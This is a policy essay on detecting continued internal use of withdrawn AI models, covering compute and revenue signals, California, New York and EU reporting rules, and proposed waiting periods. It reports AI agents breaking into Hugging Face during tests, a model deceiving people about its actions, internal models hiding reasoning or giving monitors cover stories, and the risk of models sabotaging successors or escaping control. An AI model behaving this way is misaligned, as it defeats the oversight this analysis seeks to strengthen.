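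Busy chips after a halt are therefore only weak evidence of internal use. If the freed chips have an 80% chance of being busy after a full halt and a 95% chance after a halt to public service only (invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 0.84. Finding them busy would lower the probability of a full halt from 50% to 46%.

A halt of a single model is even harder to detect. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it could give their chips to its older models, which customers could still use. Its revenue shows no obvious drop. Mowshowitz's figures for the third quarter, revenue of $16.8 billion after growth of 45%, imply about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which included the suspension. That leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic withdrew its two newest products. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three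 days, so withdrawing it removed little revenue.

The developer can track its own chips much more closely. In September, OpenAI published charts based on its internal logs and chip allocation records, including how the allocation changed when it applied safety measures. Inspectors could use records like these to tell chips used for training from chips used for agents if the records listed each job. But a developer chooses whether to publish them, and inspectors would need some way to check them against the hardware.

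### Paying for chips that nobody uses

A developer's cloud bill is a weaker signal of internal use when the developer must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, as Anthropic mostly seems to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that customers can leave at any time, while the commitments would squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slowed. A full halt would have the same effect as a collapse in demand, and Anthropic would still owe most of the money.

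Some contracts are more flexible. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX for capacity at two groups of data centres, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Even if Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a halt, it would owe another $3.75 billion. Cancellation would be fairly good evidence that the company did not plan to move its researchers' agents onto the chips freed by the halt, but it could still run a few thousand chips for its staff somewhere else.

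Outsiders know about the SpaceX agreement because SpaceX named it in its prospectus. The two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of much larger totals. If Anthropic reduced its payments to Google by a few hundred million dollars, a reader of Google's accounts would be unlikely to notice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes plans for Anthropic to set up its own data centres. This may make the evidence scarcer, because a company that owns its chips has no monthly rental bill for them.

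Computing costs also change a lot when there is no halt. They rose from 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. The third-quarter total included $5 billion for short-term capacity at unusually high prices. Based on the quarterly ratios, spending seems to have risen by more than $4 billion in three months. Internal use at the rate estimated for OpenAI would be about $40 million to $190 million a quarter at cost, far too little to notice beside a change of that size.

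Lost revenue would not quickly force a developer to switch off its internal agents, because it could pay for chips from its cash reserves. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its computing and infrastructure spending at close to $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The cash would cover about three years of that spending with no customers, although wages and the growing commitments would shorten the period.

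Financial filings could still help if a long halt left chips idle. A company that paid billions of dollars for unused capacity would probably have to explain this to its investors, and misleading them can bring lawsuits and prosecution, so the explanation would be harder to fake than a blog post announcing a halt. But it would arrive weeks after the quarter ended, and the company might report 30 idle chips out of every 100 without mentioning the 2 that staff were still using.

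### How large internal use would have to be

Energy use is the remaining possibility, and outsiders could estimate it from satellite images, the power grid or the developer's disclosures. Current estimates of computing are coarse. Epoch AI converted the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Capacity is the most power the buildings can draw, so outsiders cannot tell from it how hard the chips are working. For Google DeepMind, Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 ranged from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between AI research, cloud customers and other work.

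Suppose outsiders could do much better and measure a developer's computing with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 10% of its normal total, and that the developer leaves every freed chip idle, which makes detection easiest. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the measurement exactly matches the level expected under a full halt, the likelihood ratio favoring a full halt over continued internal use is *e*^(*d*²/2), where *d* is the internal share of computing divided by the typical error.

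| Internal use as a share of all computing | Likelihood ratio for a full halt | Probability of a full halt, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 50% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 20% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 30% | 90 | 99% |

Energy data would begin to distinguish the two kinds of halt when internal use reached about 10% of the developer's computing, and would become fairly strong evidence at 20%. If the typical error were 20%, which is still optimistic, those thresholds would double. At any of these levels, a developer could defeat the test by running other work on the freed chips.

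For OpenAI, 10% of computing would be about $5 billion a year at cost. To reach that, its researchers' use would have to grow about thirtyfold from the simple estimate of $0.16 billion, or between six and seven times from the higher estimate of $0.76 billion. If use doubled every month and OpenAI's total computing stayed the same, that would take five months from the simple estimate and less than three from the higher one. Internal use could therefore become large enough to detect during 2027. But after a halt, a developer could stop most of its agents and keep a small team working with the model, and that team's share of the computing would again be too small to measure from outside.

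## What companies must report about internal use in California, New York and the European Union

Internal use that is too small to show in a company's accounts or power consumption may still have to appear in a report to a regulator. California has required large AI developers to send such reports since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. In the European Union, lawyers disagree about whether the law covers internal use at all. (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third American state with a law on the most advanced models.)

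Suppose a large developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in New York and Dublin. On 1 March 2027 it withdraws a model from all its customers, but its researchers keep using it to help build a successor. Which reports would the developer have to make, who would read them, and could an outsider learn from them that the model was still running?

### California's confidential summaries

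The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (2026) dates from 1 January 2026.

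In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff doesn't count. When a developer deploys a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions and, for a large developer, summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. The San Francisco company would have published this report when it launched the model. SB 53 does not require it to amend the report or announce the withdrawal. If its researchers then retrain the model to be much stronger, the company does not have to publish a new report as long as the model stays inside the company. Giving an outside laboratory access would not require a new report either, provided the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model.

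Other duties continue whether or not the model is on sale. The company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. It must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, using a form with a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

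The quarterly summary seems the most likely of these to show that the withdrawn model is still running, but it covers risk, not use. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A company could accurately summarise such risks from "our internal models" without naming any model. If it made no assessment in a given quarter, it would arguably have nothing to summarise, though it might then be breaking its own framework. It can also choose another "reasonable schedule" in place of the three-month interval, as long as it tells the office in writing.

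Suppose the office receives a summary in June 2027 that does not mention the withdrawn model. A summary would certainly omit the model after a full halt. If the researchers still use the model, the probability of an omission might be 50% (an invented figure). The omission is then twice as likely after a full halt (a likelihood ratio of 2), so an official who began at even odds would put the probability of a full halt at 67%.

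The public would not see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and restricts them to officials with a specific need to know. An earlier draft may have been more open. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which examined the bill as it stood that August, lists a provision headed "Internal use assessment publication". From 2027 the office must produce an annual report, but it will cover only critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

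Few incidents are serious enough to qualify. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July probably would not have met any of these definitions.

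SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries of internal use. Kwon and Casper also note that officials receive the summaries without the underlying test results, and that neither California nor New York can independently verify them. An employee could contradict a false summary, and SB 53 protects some of the staff who might do so.

A company that lied about a halt could face a fine, depending on why it had withdrawn the model. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. If the San Francisco company had stopped selling its model because terrorists might use it to build a weapon, "nobody here uses it any more" would probably count as a statement about managing that risk. If it had withdrawn the model over an export order or a contract dispute, the law might not cover the same lie. SB 53 also excuses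 statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably protect a company that believed a shutdown was complete before it had found the last running copy, as happened at OpenAI in July.

The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an Assembly committee analysis. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter a company that size more than the fine would.

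California would learn even less about use by the federal government. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the San Francisco company kept the withdrawn model running only for the Pentagon, it might be allowed to omit that use from its summaries.

Newsom's administration wants much stronger rules. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a report released on 18 November recommends mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. The recommendations, which are not law, would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. Newsom has already signed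 SB 813, on organisations that assess AI systems independently, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Both could help supply the inspectors.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. Amendments later brought it closer to California's law; AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) dates them to 27 March 2026. The codified act, published as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company yet had to report to New York under it in December 2026.

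The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies much of SB 53, including its definition of "deploy" and its separate duty to report on internal use. The table shows the differences that matter most after a halt.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives summaries of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
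| Who decides on a schedule other than every three months | The company | The company proposes one and the office must agree |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Passing the summaries to other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Registration of developers | None | Every two years |
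| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A federal agency investigating a halt might want to see what the company had told a state, so the states' rules on sharing reports could matter a good deal. Kwon and Casper describe both laws as allowing officials to pass reports on, but California's clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, while New York's explicitly includes the summaries of internal use.

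New York's confidentiality rule also seems to contain a drafting error. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public records requests, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422, not 1421. A journalist who argued that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries would probably fail, since the same section requires the office to protect them from unauthorised access.

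A more serious weakness is that the RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". While the San Francisco company was selling its model, its New York customers were enough to bring the model under the Act. After 1 March, it has no customers there. If the company also kept the model away from its New York office and ran it on servers in Texas, it could argue that the Act no longer applied to the model, whose only remaining users would be staff. New York could reply that the model was partly developed in the state, or that past sales still count. Nobody has tested either argument, since the Act is not yet in force.

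New York would at least know whom to ask, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a registration statement that lists its offices, main owners and contacts. But Kwon and Casper point out that registration identifies developers and not their internal systems, so the entry would not change if a model were withdrawn.

The New York office could close some of these gaps itself. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could probably require a company that withdraws a model to state within a few days whether its staff still use the model. That statement would be far more useful to someone investigating a halt than a general summary of risk, because a false answer would be a lie about a specific fact.

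### Does European law reach a model that only staff use?

The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to internal use because it grew out of laws on product safety. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, from an AI system, which combines a model with the software that lets people use it. The Act applies to a system once its provider has placed it on the market or put it into service, but for a general-purpose model it mentions only placing on the market.

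Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union".

Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, argues in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers internal use. Pistillo reasons that researchers seldom work with a bare model. They use it through a coding agent or another tool, and the model and tool together form an AI system. A company that gives this system to its staff in Dublin has therefore put it into service for its own use. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider who builds its own model into such a system should also count as having placed the model on the market, so the duties for general-purpose models would apply.

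Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover a company's internal use of a weak, specialised model but not its use of the strongest general-purpose one.

Even so, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, calls the question open. Kwon and Casper largely accept Pistillo's interpretation, but they cite the memorandum for it, so their paper adds little independent support.

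The opposing reading relies on the wording of the Act. The drafters mentioned "putting into service" for systems but not for general-purpose models, presumably on purpose. Pistillo considers whether "placing on the market" could be read to include supplying a company's own staff, but concedes that this would erase most of the difference between the two terms.

Recital 97 also helps the company by stating that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption in a footnote but bases the argument on a different part of the recital. Both sides' arguments are weaker for relying on Recital 97, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

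Most of this debate concerns models that have never been released. The San Francisco company is in a weaker position because it did place its model on the European market. Under Recital 97, the duties apply "once" a model is placed on the market, with no stated end. The company would have to rely on the exception for purely internal processes, which would depend largely on the meaning of "essential". The exception would probably apply if staff used the model only to summarise their meetings. It would be less likely to apply if they used it to build a successor for sale. The company could claim that its researchers would finish the successor without the old model, only more slowly, but this would be hard to believe if the old model was writing most of the code.

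### The exemptions for research and defence

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research. Pistillo reads this as two conditions, so a model must have been both developed and put into service only for research. The San Francisco company developed its model to sell, so on this reading the model would not qualify, even if the company later used it only for research. But Pistillo notes that because the article exempts systems "or" models, a company might build a new research tool around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the tool.

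Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The exemption no longer covers the withdrawn model, which has already been released, but it could still cover a successor that the withdrawn model is helping to research and build. The Act might therefore apply to the withdrawn model but not to its successor.

The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at developing a product. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, while using a model to improve a commercial training process would not.

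There are good objections to the analogy, some of which Pistillo raises. Plenty of science is done on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. Some discoveries about how models learn will also end up in products, whatever the researchers intended. The concept of research in the EU's data protection law is also much broader, and includes technological development and privately funded work. A company could cite that law in its defence, but it would still have to explain how a former commercial product had been developed solely for science.

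The exemption for defence is clearer. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. If the San Francisco company kept its withdrawn model running only for a defence ministry, the Act would not cover that system. If the company's researchers also used it for commercial work, its use would no longer be exclusively for defence.

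### What the Commission would receive and could order

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers that sign it can meet them. When a signatory places one of the most powerful models on the market, it must give the European Commission, the EU's executive, a Model Report describing how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. If the San Francisco company had signed, the Commission would already have some information about its internal use from before the halt.

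Regulators would know less about a model that had never been on sale than about one withdrawn from sale. Kwon and Casper find that for a model that was never sold, regulators would mainly see reports of any serious incidents and the developer's general safety framework, which describes its procedures at a high level.

A signatory must update its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially. The Code's examples include access to more tools and more computing for inference. Moving the chips freed by a halt to internal agents could easily qualify. But the company itself judges whether the change undermines its earlier case that the model is safe, and a company that wanted to avoid disclosing its internal use could decide that it does not.

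The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

Under Article 93 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Restriction or withdrawal would achieve little against the San Francisco company, which has already taken its model off the market. A recall might do more, because the Act defines the recall of a system to include disabling the use of a system "made available to deployers". A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal use. Pistillo argues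 that a company whose staff use its own system could be a deployer. If so, a recall could in principle end internal use, at least in the EU.

That would be an ambitious interpretation. "Recall" normally means getting a product back from customers, and the definition refers to systems, while Article 93 is about models. The Commission might do better to use another part of the same article, which lets it request measures to reduce a serious risk after evaluating a model. It could ask the company to restrict staff access without calling this a recall. But this power too depends on whether the Act still covers the model after its withdrawal.

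Investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may soon provide a first test of these arguments. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Both had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. The Commission had already asked them by mid-October how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

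Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's July tests involved an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so the exemption may offer a much better defence for the internal model than for Sol. The Commission could therefore have its strongest legal case over Sol, even though Sol was less responsible for the break-in.

If the Commission decided that the Act covers an internal research model during testing, a company would find it harder to argue that everyday staff use of a withdrawn model was exempt, even though neither investigation would be about a halt.

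### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper's January 2026 paper compares the EU and state laws with a proposed federal one, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It identifies three gaps: unclear scope, criteria that treat a changing system as fixed, and unequal information between companies and regulators. All three affect a withdrawn model, though not always in the same way as they affect a model that was never released.

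California and New York both require a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which is partly why the scope of the requirement is unclear. Ten researchers who run thousands of agents might count as extensive use or as a small team. The company can decide which, and after a halt it has a reason to say that the use is not extensive.

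The federal bill would oblige developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would not stop staff from using it. A company could violate the bill's other requirements for years without losing access to the model.

The problem with fixed criteria gets worse over time. Customers notice when a new version of a product replaces the old one, but an internal model can change every day as staff train it on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or make copies for different teams. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and keeps modifying throughout February. By March it may have quite different abilities, yet the company might not have to disclose anything new if it judged each change too small to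 matter.

Six months after the withdrawal, researchers at the San Francisco company might be using a descendant of the model under a new name, and the company could truthfully report that nobody used the original. A regulator who wanted to know about continued use would have to ask about every model derived from the withdrawn one. OpenAI needed to do the same when it tried to shut down a whole family of models in July.

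Companies know more than regulators about how powerful their models are and how they use them. Regulators often need this information to establish that the law applies, but they cannot demand it until they have done so. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

A regulator can question a company about a publicly halted model more easily than about a secret one. It already knows that the model exists, who made it and roughly what it can do, because customers have used it and the company has published a report on it. The regulator only has to find out whether anyone is still running the model. It can ask the company, but it still needs a way to check the answer.

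### What a more useful disclosure would contain

The state laws require summaries but let developers decide most of what goes in them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific questions for developers to answer in public documents or in confidential reports to regulators. It groups them under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The table lists the questions that would help most after a halt.

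| Question for the developer | How the answer could help after a halt |
|---|---|
| How are internal models related to public ones? | It could show that staff use the withdrawn model or a descendant |
| What share of internal inference goes to internal models? | A sudden change could show that use had stopped or grown |
| Which kinds of task do the models perform? | Continued research use would be distinguishable from safety testing |
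| How long do they work without human direction? | Automated jobs may continue after employees lose access |
| Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? | A fall to zero would support a claim that staff use had ended |

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internal if it performs privileged tasks, such as research on new models, generating training data or maintaining the developer's core systems, even if customers can use it too. This is a considerable advantage for detecting continued use, because the San Francisco company would have been reporting on its model before the halt and a regulator could compare the reports from before and after. Under a definition that requires exclusively internal use, reporting would begin only with the halt, so the regulator would have no earlier reports for comparison.

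Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, have moved partway towards this approach. In 2025, Acharya and Delaney defined internal models as those that only employees, and perhaps a few outside experts, could use. Before a halt, the broader definition in Delaney and colleagues' 2026 report would cover many research versions of a public model, but not an engineer's use of the same version that customers use. As Charnock and colleagues note, Acharya and Delaney also called for outside evaluators or oversight bodies. These would address the lack of verification more directly than a longer list of questions.

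Even precise answers could fail to reveal a small group of users. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting the share of inference as an average over the month before publication. Suppose the withdrawn model accounted for 40% of a company's internal inference, and staff stopped using it halfway through the month. The average for that month would be 20%. If a small team kept using it at 2%, the average would be 21%, and outsiders couldn't tell the two cases apart. The next month's averages would be 0% and 2%, which are easy to distinguish if the company reports exact numbers for each model. But the researchers propose reporting only the combined share of all internal models, so increased use of another model could hide the change.

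Developers have some good reasons not to publish such information. The share of computing used internally can reveal a company's research strategy, and details of related models could alert competitors to a new training run long before the model's release. Describing the safeguards might help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. A company that reported that its agents worked for days without supervision could attract criticism or an investigation, although disclosure is partly meant to allow such scrutiny.

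Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing only broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or to trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. There is some precedent for giving outsiders access: David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to gain from this test because it could fix the weaknesses, but a company secretly using a withdrawn model would have much less reason to give an outsider such access.

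Public reporting could also make a halt harder to sustain. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer publicly reported that it had shifted much of its computing to internal use, its competitors might feel they had to speed up their own research. After a public halt, an honest report that the freed chips were now running research agents could have that effect. Giving the figures only to a regulator would avoid provoking competitors, but those competitors would have to trust the regulator that the company had stopped.

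## The waiting period and the public-release rule proposed in late 2026

California and New York require developers to report on the risks of internal use, but neither state limits it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build a stronger one. Two days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that the public must have access to the model during the wait, because he was worried that developers would keep their strongest models for themselves.

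### Models the public could not use

Late in November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees favoured keeping future models for internal use, perhaps giving outsiders only products built on them for fields such as science and mathematics. Others wanted to stop training new models.

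An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covered its own use of models. That implies some internal use, but the spokesperson did not name a model. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

OpenAI had already scrapped the October release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It also reportedly failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

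OpenAI said it would make later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training. This meant it would keep developing the weights from which it had made GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not say that its staff would keep using the finished model. Jackson points out that outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of what it does with those weights.

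On 30 September Google announced that, for the time being, it would give its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether Google's own researchers were using Argon. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that two months later Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement. This suggests that Gemini models help to build later ones, but it does not suggest that Argon was among the models that helped.

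The evidence is better for Anthropic. Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), and Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a Chinese news item from August, reports that Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, believes developers use their newest models internally to improve the next ones. He also said that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February and still had not released it. Neither of Patel's claims came from Anthropic.

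### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for the most advanced developers. One of its five principles is the waiting period, which is meant to slow recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models).

Developers have used AI models to help improve other models in minor ways for years, for example by getting them to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor might do the same. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. The waiting period is an attempt to separate the minor uses from the extreme one. While it lasts, a developer could not use a model with significantly greater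 capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer than 90 days.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. In *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that safety and security researchers may still use the model during that time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

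The pledge is also the clearest sign of how Anthropic uses its new models, because a promise not to use them for capability research for two weeks would be pointless if the company never expected to use them that early. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is unclear which models this covers, since Fable 5.2 went on general sale on 9 November. The 14-day wait ends whether or not the filters have improved, so Anthropic's researchers could start using a model for capability research on the fifteenth day even if the company never releases it to the public.

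The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the pledge is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Claude is six generations away from escaping human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures are probably too high because they assume that progress stops during each wait, when researchers could keep working with the previous model.

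Häggström also argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its competitors do. Amodei disagrees with the premise. He believes that developers can build AI safely and that a pause would let authoritarian states build it first.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's assurance that no security incident caused the delay. Outsiders are no better able to check this than they were to check OpenAI's pauses in the summer.

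### Patel's public-release rule

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but wants it to begin with public release. No developer could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Patel hopes this would expose faults in models sooner, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, and stop the leading company from gaining too much power.

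The rule would not force a company to release every model, or to release one before its safeguards were ready. The public version could also have more safeguards than the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, the safeguarded version of the same model, had been available to the public.

Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. A model with hidden aims could tamper with the data used to train the next one, or leave weaknesses in the software meant to contain it. The successor would then have all of the old model's dangerous abilities and some new ones.

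This argument is persuasive when a company distrusts the model itself. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently misled people about its own actions, a serious fault in a chatbot that is even worse in a system writing training code unsupervised.

The argument is much less persuasive when the company is worried that its customers will misuse the model. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 members of the public try every day to get help with a weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards. On average, one would succeed every day. If the company instead gave the model only to vetted staff, and one employee made one such attempt a year, it would expect one success in a thousand years. A model could therefore be well behaved and still be far more dangerous if released to the public. Anthropic's pause in general releases seems to be such a case, since the company is waiting for better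 filters against misuse.

Patel would probably answer that the agents are more dangerous than the staff, because they might do harm nobody asked for. That may be true, but it is a reason to test the agents thoroughly before they do research, and public release is only one way to test them.

### Are the safety problems the same?

Patel also argues that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before a model builds its successor. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model.

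The two tasks overlap less than this suggests. A filter for weapons requests has to detect a dangerous subject in a conversation, where it may be disguised, while a monitor of research agents has to detect deliberate flaws in thousands of lines of plausible code. A company could be good at one and bad at the other. Patel's own essay lists building the right classifiers among the tasks that public release adds and that slow a company's research. If release needs filters that research doesn't, the problems of release are not strictly a subset of the problems of research.

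A company can also watch a small staff more closely than it can watch millions of customers. It knows who they are, can record everything they ask, and can remove their access quickly, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Having few users is therefore reassuring about misuse by people, but not about the behavior of agents, because a few researchers may run thousands of agents and companies have a poor record of monitoring them. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a cover story.

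Release could also help foreign rivals. A Chinese developer could use the American model to speed up its research while the American company had to wait. Patel proposes that the public version refuse to do frontier AI research. That would help if the refusals were reliable, but it would also weaken the public test, because customers would never see how the model behaved in the work that makes it most dangerous.

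*Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), a post by AdamYedidia on the forum LessWrong, seems to be the only published reply so far to Patel's proposal, which is three days old. AdamYedidia would rather stop frontier development altogether but finds most of the essay convincing and considers the amendment a big improvement. However, AdamYedidia doubts that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. This doubt seems justified, because a model that behaves well when it answers homework questions might behave differently with access to the company's training systems.

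### Would companies stop releasing their best models?

Patel's remaining premise is that the gap between internal and public models will grow. Public release takes time and work, including arrangements with cloud companies, legal review, and training for tasks that do not matter to AI research, such as designing slides. Public release may also become unpopular if each new model takes over more office jobs. Revenue from customers will matter less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

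Even if companies kept releasing models after the same delay, faster progress would widen the gap in ability between their internal and public models. If the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months, a model held back for four months could complete tasks twice as long as the public one could. If that length doubled every two months, the held-back model could complete tasks four times as long.

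AdamYedidia quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. More than 70% of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. If customers use the other 30 of every 100 chips and account for two-thirds of Claude's use, Anthropic's own use of Claude takes about 15 chips.

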